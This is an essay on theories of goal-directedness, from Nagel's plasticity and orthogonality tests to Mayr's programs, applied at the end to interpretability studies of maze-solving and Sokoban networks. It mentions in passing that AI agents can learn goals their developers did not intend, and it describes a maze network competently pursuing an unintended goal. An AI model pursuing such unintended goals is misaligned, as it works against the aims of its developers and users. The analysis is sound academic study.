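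The marble seems to fail. Let θ be its angle from the bottom of a round bowl, measured at the center of the sphere of which the bowl is a part. Gravity pulls the marble back along the surface with a force of

F = mg sin θ,

where m is its mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a 5-gram marble, the force is about 0.009 newtons at 10 degrees and 0.025 newtons at 30 degrees. Nobody can put the marble at 10 degrees and give it the pull that belongs to 30. The displacement is the disturbance and the pull is the compensation, and the first fixes the second.

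Orthogonality also excludes the room whose heater has a fixed output. The temperatures inside and outside determine the room's heat loss, so an investigator can't list the heat loss as a separate variable that compensates for the cold.

Nagel's example was the Watt governor, a device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. Two weighted arms spin with the engine. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outward and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine. If an engineer disconnects the governor, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms. Nagel added that if a law of nature connected the speed to the spread, the system would not count as goal-directed.

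### Links through law and links through organization

Woodfield, criticizing Nagel's earlier account, pointed out that the disturbance and the compensation in a working system are not independent. With the governor attached, the engine's speed determines the spread of the arms, much as the marble's displacement determines the pull on it. Without this dependence, the system wouldn't compensate. Requiring independence therefore seems to exclude the systems Nagel wanted to include.

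Nagel answered in 1977 that the system itself may connect the variables, as long as the laws of nature alone do not. People sweat more when they get hotter because of how their bodies are organized, even though a physiologist might call the connection a law. Dogs mostly pant instead, and nerve damage can stop a person from sweating. Similarly, an electrician could rewire a thermostat so that the heater came on when the room was too warm, without violating any law of physics.

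Bedau replies that the marble passes this version too. If someone shatters the bowl or slices off its sides, a displaced marble no longer returns, so the marble's return depends on how its system is organized and not on the laws of nature alone.

The formula for the marble shows that Bedau is right, because it combines a law with a fact about the bowl. The law is that gravity pulls a marble down a slope with a force of mg sin φ, where φ is the steepness of the surface. The fact is that the steepness at each point in a round bowl equals θ. Under the same law, a marble displaced near the middle of a flat-bottomed dish stays where it is, because the steepness there is zero, and a marble on an upturned bowl rolls away from the center. Similarly, in the heater, physics determines how much heat a given current produces, and the wiring determines how much current flows at each temperature.

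A more promising difference is the source of the energy. Wallenmaier points out that in a negative feedback circuit, the energy for regulation comes from the controller, not the disturbance. A push that moves the marble up the side of the bowl supplies the energy that brings it back, but an open window in winter supplies no energy to the heater, which draws its power from elsewhere. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow similarly required that an active object supply the energy for its own behavior.

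A separate source of energy is not enough by itself, however. If fusion in the sun's core speeds up, the core expands and cools, which slows the fusion down again. The energy comes from the fusion, but few people would say that the sun has the goal of shining steadily. Orthogonality does help here, because the temperature, density and composition of the core fix the rate of fusion by physical law, and the sun has no equivalent of a wire that someone could cut. Nagel could therefore exclude the marble by its energy source and the sun by orthogonality, but he would still have to explain why the source of the energy matters to whether something has a goal.

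Tugby suggests that negative feedback is a mechanism that gives a system the independence Nagel wanted, and finds it difficult to think of a feedback system whose controlling variables are linked by law. The sun is such a system if feedback only means a loop in which a change reduces itself. If feedback requires a sensor, as in a thermostat, the sun is not a counterexample to Tugby's suggestion.

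### Which variables count

Whether the marble passes also depends on which variables the investigator chooses. Its position and velocity are independent, since a marble 10 degrees from the bottom may be at rest or moving in either direction at various speeds. A physicist needs both to predict its path. With these two variables, the investigator can describe the velocity that the marble gains toward the bottom as compensating for its displacement, so the marble passes. It fails if she instead chooses position and force and takes the bowl as given.

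Nagel could tell her to list whichever variable begins the compensation. For the marble, this is the pull, which acts as soon as the marble is displaced and causes the velocity to build up. In the heated room, she would list the heater's output rather than the movement of warm air across the room. The rule is sensible, but it concerns the order of causes, and the definition of orthogonality doesn't imply it.

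Bedau tries several other ways of specifying the variables and finds a counterexample to each. The first allows any two independent variables. A pendulum hanging from a rubber band then passes the test, because air temperature affects the length of the band and gravity doesn't determine air temperature. Most real pendulums are subject to some influence of this kind.

Nagel might instead require two independent restoring variables, like the kidneys and muscles that regulate the water in the blood. But a pendulum with a steel weight that swings above a magnet also has two, since gravity and magnetism both pull it back. Requiring the two variables to be coordinated would exclude the magnetic pendulum, but also the kidneys and muscles, because in Nagel's simplified description they respond to the water in the blood and not to each other.

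The philosopher Robert Van Gulick proposed that the causal connection between disturbance and compensation must not be simple and direct. Bedau's counterexample is a pendulum that hangs from a balloon by a rubber band, whose temperature depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The connection is very indirect, but the pendulum has no more of a goal than an ordinary one.

Garson describes such additions to Nagel's test as a "mechanistic" turn, because they concern what is inside the system. According to Tugby, Garson contrasts a ball, which is the same all the way through, with a goal-directed system, whose distinct parts make different contributions. This distinguishes a marble from a steam engine, but Bedau's pendulums also have many distinct parts. To exclude them, the test would have to require that the parts work together toward the goal, and an account of goal-directedness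 can't take the goal as given.

All these additions make the test stricter, so they can't help with goal-directed behavior that the test wrongly excludes. Tugby mentions that Ehring used a lottery example to question whether plasticity and persistence are necessary. A person who buys one ticket is trying to win, but she can do nothing to compensate for a bad draw.

Nissen and Garson raise a similar problem for anyone who requires negative feedback. If a feedback system must receive signals from its target, scientists' search for a chemical element that doesn't exist is not goal-directed. A defender can reply that the scientists still receive feedback, because they learn from each negative result that they have not reached their goal and should look elsewhere. But a defender who says this no longer requires the signals to come from the target.

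### Relative to which laws?

Nagel's remark about the governor referred to "known" laws of nature. Suppes reports that Nagel accepted this relativity to current knowledge as an honest admission about the state of science. Taken literally, it means that a system would stop being goal-directed when physicists discovered a law connecting two variables it depends on that they had considered independent, although nothing in the system had changed. By the same reasoning, the marble would actually have had a goal for people who knew no mechanics.

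This confuses what is true with what people have reason to believe. People once had reason to believe that whales were fish, but whales were mammals even then. Nagel could avoid the problem by referring to the laws that hold, whether or not anyone knows them. Goal-directedness would then not depend on what people know, though any particular judgment about it might be wrong.

The risk of error is often small, because an investigator doesn't need a complete list of laws. A single mismatch between a room's temperature and its heater's output shows that no exceptionless law ties them together, and anyone whose thermostat has broken has observed one. The risk is greater inside a living cell, where two quantities may always change together and biologists may not yet be able to change one without the other. They would have to leave open whether the two are orthogonal until they could.

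### Bedau's appeal to value

Bedau thinks that every attempt of this kind will fail, because the marble's return to the bottom of the bowl benefits nobody, and no amount of organization can change that. A woodpecker's search for grubs benefits the woodpecker, and a governor benefits the people who use the engine. Bedau concludes that for a system to be goal-directed, its behavior must be of value to something with interests, such as a person, an animal or a plant. He treats this condition as necessary but not sufficient, and adds that it may be met if someone merely intended or believed the behavior to be valuable.

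To support this, Bedau imagines an animal that keeps its balance with an organ resembling a marble in a bowl. The marble moves exactly as an ordinary one does, but its movement now contributes to a goal because, he says, the animal benefits from it.

Nagel could say instead that the marble is now part of an animal, which passes his test. Bedau anticipates this and answers that being part of a larger, complex system isn't sufficient, since a solar system can also contain simple equilibrium systems. But his answer works only against someone who thinks complexity is enough. Nagel would require the larger system to be plastic, persistent and suitably organized, and Bedau's solar system need not be.

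Bedau's appeal to value also gives a doubtful result for the weapon that Rosenblueth and Wiener imagined, which is organized to kill innocent people. If it followed its victims around corners, it would still seem to be pursuing them, even if this benefited nobody and nobody wanted it to. Bedau's objections to orthogonality are therefore stronger than the replacement he offers.

### Guidance by fields

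Some writers question whether Nagel needed to exclude simple physical systems. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, reject the assumption that living things have goals and nonliving things only appear to. According to their "field theory", a goal-directed entity is inside something larger that guides it, which they call a field. A homing torpedo, for example, moves through the sound that spreads out from a ship. The torpedo can reach the ship from different starting points (plasticity) and correct its course after straying (persistence) because the sound is present in all those places.

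McShea and Babcock apply the same idea to organisms. A dung beetle tries to roll its ball in a straight line away from the dung pile, before other beetles can steal it, and uses the Milky Way to keep its course on uneven ground. In a fruit fly embryo, cells release molecules whose concentration varies from one end of the embryo to the other. These gradients help determine where the segments, the head and the limbs form. McShea and Babcock argue that a single cell's genes can't supply this guidance, because they contain no information about where the cell is.

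In an earlier paper, *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, Babcock and McShea (2023) extend the theory to purely physical systems and criticize Mayr's separation of law-governed processes from programmed ones. They think Mayr was trying to avoid a conflict between goals and determinism that doesn't exist. Something that pursues a goal must be able to fail, so it needs some freedom, but only with respect to a larger system. They illustrate this with a helium balloon drifting around a room. The balloon determines roughly where its atoms are on average, but each atom can be anywhere inside it, even if physical laws determine every collision.

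This freedom resembles Nagel's independence, because the state of the whole doesn't fix the state of the part at a given moment. But the marble has this freedom too, since it can be anywhere in the bowl while gravity and the bowl guide it to the bottom. Field theory therefore offers no obvious reason to exclude the marble.

The theory explains where a torpedo gets its information better than it explains why the torpedo uses that information. If two torpedoes are in the same sound field and one has a broken homing device, only the working one turns toward the ship, so the difference between them is internal. McShea and Babcock accept that internal mechanisms matter, and say that a sunflower needs both a mechanism for turning and guidance from outside. But then they also need to say which mechanisms make a thing goal-directed, which is the question Nagel was trying to answer.

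Tugby suggests another way to include the marble, which he connects with McShea's and Babcock's work. Nagel already allowed degrees of goal-directedness, so he could have said that the marble has a low degree of it. Rosenblueth and Wiener seem to have held a similar view in 1950, when they counted a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel as goal-directed. Treating goal-directedness as a matter of degree would answer Nagel's worry that the concept would become useless if it applied to nearly everything. Temperature is a useful concept even though every object has one, because objects differ in how hot they are.

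The suggestion works only with a scale on which the marble scores low. Lee and McShea's measures don't provide one, since a falling stone gets the highest possible scores. The range of disturbances that a system can handle is a better guide. The marble recovers from a flick but not from a steady wind. If the wind pushes it sideways with a force equal to a tenth of its weight, it settles about 6 degrees from the bottom (where tan θ = 0.1) until the wind drops. A thermostat with a powerful enough heater keeps a room near 20°C however long the cold weather lasts.

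Even this difference is one of degree, because a Watt governor lets the engine run slightly slower under a heavier load. Wallenmaier complained that Sommerhoff's and Nagel's definitions fit only perfect regulators, whereas the body often relies on hormones in the blood, which are less dependable than wires and switches. He proposed measuring a regulator's efficiency by comparing how much of a disturbance gets through with and without the controller. If the controller reduces the amount to a quarter, its efficiency is 75 percent.

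## Finding which goal a system has

Nagel's procedure begins with a proposed goal state, G, and checks whether the system compensates for whatever threatens G. This works well if the system normally reaches G and nobody doubts that G is the right state to propose. But some goal-directed systems never reach their goals, and others maintain several states at once.

### A stream that has dried up

Okasha describes a salmon whose home stream has dried up. The fish swims up the river like any other salmon, and its behavior seems just as goal-directed. This is a problem for Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, who wrote that for a goal to be attained, "some signals from the goal are necessary at some time", because a stream that no longer exists can't send signals. Their definition of a goal doesn't fit either, because it requires a final relation to some other object or event, and the salmon has no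 stream to reach.

According to Tugby, Richard Taylor raised the problem of missing goals in 1950, in an exchange with the cyberneticians Rosenblueth and Wiener. In *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, the two complained that there was little in their paper to which Taylor did not "emphatically object". The philosopher Israel Scheffler developed the problem in 1959 and again in a 1963 book. He argued that someone who relies on behavior can attribute a goal only by observing the conditions in which similar behavior occurred in the past.

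Past behavior may be enough to identify the salmon's goal. In earlier years, other salmon from the same stream swam the same way, got around obstacles and arrived, so an investigator can test the kind of system instead of the individual. But this approach fails if no system of that kind has ever succeeded. There are no past successes to examine when scientists look for a chemical element that doesn't exist, or when a badly damped machine overshoots its target every time.

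Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, pointed out that negative feedback can also be described as the effects of an object's behavior acting back on the object and opposing whatever it is doing. This description doesn't mention a target, so it can apply when the target is missing, but for the same reason it doesn't identify the goal. Taylor suspected that nobody could identify a machine's goal without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

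### The thermostat's metal strip

Many older thermostats contain a strip of two metals that expand by different amounts, so the strip bends as its temperature changes. Suppose its curvature at 20 degrees is c. If the air cools, the strip bends away from c and closes a circuit, which turns on the heater. The thermostat thus keeps the air at 20 degrees and the strip at curvature c. When cold weather or an open window disturbs these states, the heater restores them, so both pass Nagel's test.

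An experimenter can tell the two possible goals apart by shining a lamp on the strip so that it is always 5 degrees warmer than the air. The strip is then at 20 degrees when the air is at 15. If it is 0 degrees outside, the heater in the earlier example therefore settles at an average of 1.5 kilowatts instead of 2. The system has kept the strip's curvature constant and let the room cool to 15 degrees.

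This result suggests that the goal is the curvature, although hardly anyone who owns a thermostat would say so. Wright used the same method when he proposed moving a lamp to find out what plankton were aiming at, and concluded that it was a level of light. A missile that chases a decoy raises a similar question. Its behavior suggests that it is pursuing a source of heat, but Tugby thinks its goal is still to destroy the aircraft. (The question also arises for AI agents that have learned a goal their developers did not intend.)

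Nagel's best reply is that a system can have more than one goal. By his definition, the thermostat is directively organized with respect to both the air temperature and the strip's curvature, though it maintains the curvature against a wider range of disturbances. Okasha gives this reply some support, since he thinks that "the" goal, like "the" function, is probably partly a matter of convention. The strip and the air are parts of the same causal loop, so it may matter little whether an investigator names the curvature or the temperature as the goal.

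The reply is much weaker for an example of Scheffler's that Tugby discusses. A cat crouches in front of a mousehole, but nothing comes out. Most people would say the cat is trying to catch a mouse, yet its crouching is also consistent with trying to catch a bird. Catching a mouse and catching a bird are not two stages of one process, so the choice between them is not just a matter of emphasis. Scheffler called this the "difficulty of multiple goals".

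Tugby gives the example of a baby who cries at night while his parents are asleep. He may have wanted milk, play or a cuddle, but since nobody came, his behavior doesn't show which. If goal-directedness consists only in patterns of behavior, there may be no fact about which he wanted, not just no way for his parents to find out.

### Failing and giving up

The philosopher Lowell Nissen called theories like these "trial and success" theories and complained that they leave out "the large amount of behavior directed to goals never reached". Okasha adds that people often pursue a goal briefly and then do something else. When an action fails, they may try another way to reach the same goal, but they may also change their goal or give up.

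Suppose a man decides to learn the piano and quits after two lessons. Nagel can say that persistence has limits and comes in degrees. During those lessons the man repeated the bars he had played wrongly, so he compensated for some disturbances, though not many. This is a good reply for people who make some effort before they stop. It doesn't cover Nissen's case of someone who wants to unlock a door but would give up at the sight of an intimidating lock. She has the goal but would not compensate for even the first obstacle.

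Faulty systems cause a different problem. Bedau points out that they can be plastic and persistent with respect to a state that isn't their goal. For example, a thermostat that reads 3 degrees too high will keep the room at 17 degrees when its owner has set it to 20. Nagel could accept that the system is now organized to maintain 17 degrees, and that people call this a fault only because they want 20.

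That answer is less convincing for animals. Tugby cites Ehring's example of a bird of prey that consistently misses its mark, wounding its prey without killing it. An observer who went by the usual outcome would conclude that the bird was trying to wound it.

### What the system would do

Woodfield suggested that a defender of Nagel's approach should consider both what a system does and what it would do in other conditions. Tugby describes another of Scheffler's examples, in which a dog trapped in a cave paws at the door. The dog never gets out, but it would have left if someone had opened the door. Similarly, the salmon would have entered its home stream if the stream had still contained water.

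This repair fits Nagel's aims, since it still relies only on behavior and organization. Nagel said that the kidneys would have responded differently if more water had entered the blood. Sommerhoff's definition of directive correlation also refers to what would happen under different conditions.

However, what a system would do can suggest too many goals. The cat would have chased a mouse if one had come out of the hole, but Scheffler pointed out that it would also have gone to a bowl of cream if one had appeared. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett gives a stricter formula in *Cognitive ethology*. An animal has G as its goal if it reliably does whatever would bring about G, provided it is physically able to. For example, an animal whose goal is eating will kill or climb when doing so would lead to food.

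Bennett's formula connects the goal with the means, which suggests an experiment. If someone blocks the mousehole while the cat is watching and the cat leaves, its crouching depended on what might come out of the hole. Removing a bowl of cream from the next room would not affect the crouching, because crouching by the mousehole is not a way to get cream.

The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed a test that could also show whether the cat's goal is a mouse or a bird. In the version Okasha describes, a rat learns to press a lever for a reward, and the experimenter then makes the reward unattractive to it. If the rat stops pressing, it was pressing to get the reward, but if it continues, it is acting from habit. Similarly, an experimenter could make mice, but not birds, unattractive to the cat and see whether it still waits at mouseholes. Dickinson intended his test to detect a mental representation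 of the goal, but a follower of Nagel could use the results without accepting that interpretation.

Turning these experiments into a definition is harder. Tugby imagines that it is freezing outside the cave. When the door opens, the dog feels the cold and decides to stay, although it had been trying to get out. Adding "unless its goal changes" would make the definition circular, because it would use the word it was meant to explain.

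Tugby compares this with a problem about electrical wires that the philosopher C. B. Martin raised. A wire can be live even if no current would flow when a conductor touched it, because a device might cut the power at the instant of contact. So being live can't simply mean that current would flow on contact. The philosopher David Lewis suggested asking instead what would happen if the relevant properties of the thing itself stayed the same for long enough. For the dog, this means asking what it would do if it didn't change its mind.

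But the definition doesn't exclude outside interference, such as shadows that always disorient a bird as it dives at its prey. Adding that nothing must get in the way doesn't help. If that means "nothing that prevents the outcome", the definition amounts to saying that the outcome would occur unless something prevented it.

These objections are more serious for a definition than for an investigation, because a naturalist can open the cave door on a warm day, just as an electrician can test a wire after removing the device. Tugby mentions a promising proposal by David Manley and Ryan Wasserman that a thing has a disposition if it would respond in the right way in a suitable proportion of cases. This fits Nagel's view that goal-directedness comes in degrees. But someone still has to say what proportion is suitable, and a bird that always misses would still not meet it.

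Tugby's own solution is to treat goal-directedness as a power. Salt in a dry jar has the power to dissolve even if nobody ever puts it in water. Similarly, the cat could have a power directed at catching mice even if no mouse appeared, and that power would explain what the cat would do. On this view there is a fact about what the cat's goal is, but the view treats being directed at an end as a basic feature of the world, whereas Nagel was trying to explain it in other terms. It also gives an investigator no new way to discover the goal. Tugby concedes that the theory may not cover impossible goals, such as finding an element that doesn't exist.

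### Whether the goal is good for anything

Bedau required goal-directed behavior to be of value in order to exclude marbles and pendulums, but one could also use this requirement to choose between rival goals. A room at 20 degrees benefits the people in it, whereas a strip with curvature c benefits them only by helping to keep the room warm.

The difficulty is whether to count such indirect benefits. If they count, the strip's curvature is still a possible goal. If only direct benefits count, the goal is the air temperature. But the plankton's goal would then probably be safety from predators, even though they also follow a laboratory lamp that doesn't make them any safer. Counting only direct benefits would remove the difference between a goal and a function.

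The requirement doesn't help identify the cat's goal, because a mouse, a bird and a bowl of cream would all be good for it. The salmon is also a problem, since swimming toward a dry stream does it no good. Bedau could say that this kind of behavior normally benefits salmon, but he would then be judging the fish by what usually happens to others like it, as the defender of the feedback account did.

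Bedau openly abandons Nagel's aim. He traces the faults of the system-property view to its attempt to be quantitative, descriptive and free of values. He holds that something can be good for a thing only if that thing has interests of its own, whatever anyone else thinks of it. Water is good for a plant in this sense. The whirlpool in a draining bathtub also needs water to continue, but nothing is good or bad for it.

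If values are only attitudes that people project onto nature, then on Bedau's account goals may be projections too. He replies that people can discover by ordinary investigation whether a plant is healthy. This is reasonable for plants, but an investigator couldn't find the thermostat's goal by studying the thermostat alone. She would also have to know what temperature is good for the people in the room, or at least what they believe is good for them.

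### An inner state that represents the goal

Okasha thinks we should drop the "behaviorist pretence" and look inside the system, as Mayr did. He doubts that organisms contain programs of the kind Mayr described, so he proposes that goal-directed processes arise partly from an inner state that represents the goal. The system may compare the represented goal with its actual state and then act to reduce the difference. Okasha says some, but not all, animal behavior works this way. The representation doesn't have to be conscious, since cognitive scientists already attribute unconscious representations to organisms and their parts.

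This proposal can identify a system's goal even when the system doesn't reach it. The salmon can still represent its home stream after the stream has dried up. The man who gave up the piano represented himself as playing it until he lost interest. If the cat crouches because it represents a mouse, its goal is to catch a mouse, even if it would have preferred cream. The faulty thermostat is still set to 20, though it keeps the room at 17.

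The philosopher Frederick Adams suggested in 1979 that the position of a thermostat's dial represents its target, but the problem of rival goals arises here too. In a simple thermostat with a metal strip, turning the dial can change the curvature at which the strip closes the circuit, so the dial's position could represent either that curvature or an air temperature. The numbers printed around the dial are in degrees, but the mechanism would work the same way without them.

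Okasha therefore needs a theory of what makes an inner state represent one thing and not another. One well-known theory, teleosemantics, relies on natural selection. According to Barandiaran and Rama's *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, its classical version requires the processes that produce a behavior to function in accordance with their evolutionary history. This might settle what the cat represents, but it would make the cat's goal depend on the past, which Nagel and Mayr both wanted to keep out of their tests.

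Tugby doubts that a thermostat literally represents anything, since it has nothing like a mind. He adds that the ability to represent things that don't exist may itself be teleological, in which case it can't help to explain teleology in other terms. Okasha can avoid the first worry by saying that representation is much simpler than thought. But his proposal may exclude some of the processes that Nagel and Mayr wanted to include. For a tadpole's development to count as goal-directed, its genes would presumably have to represent the adult frog, and Okasha admits that the idea of genes representing anything like this is controversial.

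The *Portia* spiders that Okasha describes may be a difficult case too. They hunt by making detours around obstacles, even when this means losing sight of their prey. Experiments have shown that a spider chooses its direction at each moment by a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of view, although it seems to scan the ground and plan a route. The spider needs no representation of the route, and perhaps none of its prey once the prey is out of sight. If so, Okasha would have to deny that this part of the hunt is goal-directed, though it is a good example of plasticity.

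The proposal no longer judges by behavior alone, but it departs from Nagel less than it seems to. His definition also refers to how a system's parts are organized, which includes the connection between a dial and a heater. Nagel could add a requirement that some part of the system determine which state it maintains, so that changing this part changes the goal. An investigator could test this by turning the dial, without deciding whether the dial represents anything. But Nagel would have to give up his neutrality about mechanisms, and he would still have to choose between the air and the strip.

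### Garson's and Okasha's verdict

Okasha, citing a 2018 work by Garson, concludes that attempts to make the system-property view work have arguably failed. He says no version can exclude the marble, identify a single goal, and also allow for goals that a system never reaches or that involve something nonexistent. Okasha thinks the underlying problem is that a system's actual behavior is compatible with too many goals. He also argues that plasticity and persistence are poor marks of human purposes. People count writing an article as goal-directed because the writer has a goal in mind, not because writing resembles the regulation of body temperature.

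Nagel's followers have trouble with all of these cases, but Okasha's standard is strict. His own proposal doesn't yet meet it, because it needs a further theory of representation to identify a single goal. His demand for a single goal is also hard to reconcile with his remark that "the" goal is partly conventional. His argument is strongest for the cat and the baby, where hardly anyone would accept that the choice of goal is conventional. Even in those cases, experiments like Dickinson's can rule out many of the rival goals.

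More recent writers have kept parts of Nagel's view by giving up one of his aims. McShea, Lee and Babcock treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree, so they don't need to exclude the marble. Tugby keeps plasticity and persistence, but treats them as features of a power that he doesn't try to explain in other terms.

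## Whether trained network weights are a program

To apply Mayr's test to a neural network, an investigator first has to decide which part of it could be the program. There are at least five candidates:

- The training code scores the network's outputs and adjusts its weights. It may mention a goal explicitly, for instance by awarding 10 points for reaching a piece of cheese. But it has normally finished before anyone uses the network, and deleting it then would change nothing that the network does.
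- The code that runs the network multiplies and adds numbers and passes on the results. Two networks with the same layout can share this code and do entirely different things.
- The weights are the numbers that training has adjusted.
- The prompt is the text that a language model receives at the start of a run, such as a request to repair a faulty program.
- The activity consists of the numbers that the network's units compute from their input during a run. Researchers call these numbers activations. They change with the input, and the network doesn't need to keep them when the run is over.

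The weights are the natural candidate for a program that guides a particular run toward a goal, because they exist before the run and differ between networks that do different things. But the prompt or the network's activity might contain part of what Mayr required. The training code and the code that runs the network are not good candidates. The training code is part of the network's history, like natural selection in the history of a bird, and the code that runs the network is more like the cell machinery that reads DNA.

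### Weights and Mayr's checklist

The weights are material, since each copy is a physical pattern in a computer's memory. They exist before the network runs and normally stay fixed while it runs. They also control what happens, because loading different weights into the same computer, with the same code and input, usually changes the output.

However, all this is also true of an untrained network. Its random weights determine its outputs just as strictly but don't lead to a goal, much as a valley determines a river's course without giving it a goal. Weights as such are therefore not a program, and if trained weights are one, it is because of how training changed them.

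It is harder to say whether weights are coded information. That depends on whether they stand for anything in the task, not on whether a computer stores them as bits, since it could store rainfall figures the same way. A single weight specifies only how strongly one unit affects another and has no fixed meaning such as "cheese". In this respect weights are more like the binding sites in DNA, which specify how strongly molecules stick to them, than like the triplets, which stand for amino acids.

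Weights and DNA both need machinery to read them. This is less of a problem for calling weights a program, because the computer is complete before the run begins, while an embryo has to make much of its own machinery. Weights are closer to Mayr's somatic programs than to DNA. The training code produces the weights, which then work without it, much as the program in a turkey's nervous system works without further instructions from the bird's genes.

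The last item on the checklist, which requires a program to contain a blueprint of the goal and instructions for using it, is the hard one. Mayr added that a program must give instructions and not merely describe a situation, so it isn't enough for a network to contain information about mazes or cheese. Researchers have searched networks that play simple games for something like the stored 20 in a digital thermostat, a value an investigator can change to give the device a new goal.

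### A network that looks for cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network with 3.5 million adjustable numbers that steers a simulated mouse through a maze. Other researchers had trained it by rewarding it for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes steered the mouse to the cheese and sometimes toward the top right.

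In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes split at a fork, the mouse reached the cheese 71 percent of the time. A statistical model that used only three distances, including the distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted the outcome correctly in 82 percent of cases. The network's behavior therefore depended partly on the layout of the maze, and the mouse was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was close to the fork.

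Halfway through the network, the activity consists of 32,768 numbers, arranged in 128 grids of 16 by 16 called channels. Positions in a grid correspond roughly to positions in the maze. In 11 of the channels, Mini and colleagues saw that high numbers marked the location of the cheese.

To check whether these channels affected the mouse's route, they replaced the numbers in them with numbers from a different maze. Across 200 mazes, the most likely move at the fork changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, but in only 11 percent when it was in the same place.

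They then tried changing a single number. When they set one position in one channel to 5.5, the mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked best for squares near the usual route to the top right. To measure the effect, they took the probability of each move along the direct path to the chosen square and calculated the geometric mean,

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n),

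which allows a fair comparison between long and short paths. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better still, so other parts of the network must also track it.

The edit seems to make the network respond as if the cheese were somewhere else, rather than give it a new goal. It looks more like shining a lamp on a thermostat's metal strip than turning the dial. Another experiment supports this interpretation. Mini and colleagues calculated the difference that the presence of cheese made to the network's activity and subtracted it. The network then often behaved as if there were no cheese in the maze.

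The edited number can't be Mayr's blueprint, because it is part of the network's activity and doesn't exist before the run. The weights make a high number in these channels attract the mouse. To change the network's goal, an experimenter would have to change the weights so that the mouse looked for something other than cheese.

### Nobody chose the corner

Mayr's statements differ on whether any artifact could pass his test. In 1961 he wrote, in a passage that Junger excerpts, that an animal's genetically based purposive action is "no more nor less purposive than the actions of a computer" programmed to respond to its inputs. In a later essay he denied that inanimate nature contains anything like DNA programs, but made an exception for "man-made machines". He also held that a program's origin doesn't matter. If so, the fact that training produced the weights doesn't count against calling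 them a program.

Mayr later held that artifacts are only analogs of teleonomic things and that a true program must have evolved. By that standard, trained weights are not a true program, whatever they contain. Someone could stretch "evolved" to include training, which also tends to keep changes that improve a score, but then the requirement would no longer exclude artifacts. Mayr also remarked that the owner, not the thermostat, determines the temperature of the house, which suggests that a network's goals belong to its developers or users.

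The maze network is a problem for that remark. Its developers rewarded it for reaching cheese, and none of them chose the top right as a goal. If its goals had to come from its developers, a trip to the top right would just be a failed attempt to reach the cheese. But the mouse passes the turning to the cheese and finds its way through the maze to the region where the cheese used to be, without wandering or getting stuck. AI researchers call this goal misgeneralization, which means that a system competently pursues an unintended goal in new conditions.

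A defender of Mayr's remark could say that the training mazes set this goal, since the cheese was always in the top right of those mazes. The goal probably did arise that way, but the training mazes are part of the network's history, which Mayr wanted to leave out of the definition. His claim that origin is irrelevant therefore fits this case better than the remark does.

This doesn't show that the weights contain a blueprint of the corner. The mouse stops short of the extreme corner by default, so the weights may only produce a tendency to move up and to the right. Such a tendency would be more like the slope of a valley than the temperature set on a thermostat.

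### Plans in Sokoban networks

Better evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays on an 8-by-8 board with four boxes. The network has three layers and goes through them three times before each move. Its designers did not build in a model of the game's rules or a procedure for planning.

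Bush and colleagues counted the network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated their consequences, and acted on them. They used probes to look for plans. A probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to a network's activity to predict something else. For each square, one probe predicted whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction. The probes did far better than similar formulas that used only the layout of the board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

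As the network computed, the routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets. When a short route was blocked, the network sometimes replaced it with a longer one that worked. When Bush and colleagues made the player wait for five steps before moving, the predicted routes became more accurate. They also checked the network repeatedly during the first 50 million moves of training, and found that it began to benefit from waiting at about the time the probes began to find good plans.

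An accurate prediction doesn't show that the activity causes the moves. Bush and colleagues therefore built levels with a short route and a long one, and tried to make the network take the long one. At each square, a layer's activity is a list of 32 numbers, g, and the probe has a matching list, w, for each possible prediction. They changed the activity by adding the two:

g′ = g + w.

They tested 200 levels in which the player had a short route and a long one, and 200 in which a box did. On the short route they added the list for "never", which means that the player or box would not use that square. At the start of the long route they added the list for the direction they wanted. As a control, they added random lists of similar size. The table shows the percentage of levels the network solved by the long route.

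| Route changed | Numbers added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's | From probes | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Player's | Random | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's | From probes | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's | Random | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The random numbers worked surprisingly often, and their results varied widely, but the probes' numbers did much better in every layer. The plan is therefore a cause of the moves and comes before them. If the process is one push, the plan exists beforehand, as Mayr required. But if the process is solving the whole level, the plan doesn't qualify, because the network forms it only after the level begins. Something in the weights must already ensure that the network's plans lead to the targets.

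Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, looked for this in the weights of a similar network. They identified 59 channels that hold the plan. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the rate at which the network solved levels by 57.6 percent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still reduced it by 41.3 percent, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

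They then examined the weights that connect the channels, and found groups with different jobs:

- Some respond to the image of a box or a target and start a piece of path beside it.
- Others extend a path one square at a time, forward from a box or backward from a target.
- Others put negative numbers at walls and other obstacles. The weights that extend paths also carry these numbers back along a bad path, which erases it.
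- Where two paths compete, a fourth group lets the stronger one suppress the weaker.

The network's weights are the closest match so far to Mayr's blueprint and instructions. The weights that start paths at targets specify where the boxes should end up, and the other weights turn those destinations into a route. The network applies the same weights at every square, much as every cell in an embryo contains the same DNA. No weight represents a solved puzzle, just as none of Calcott's flying robots has a picture of the formation.

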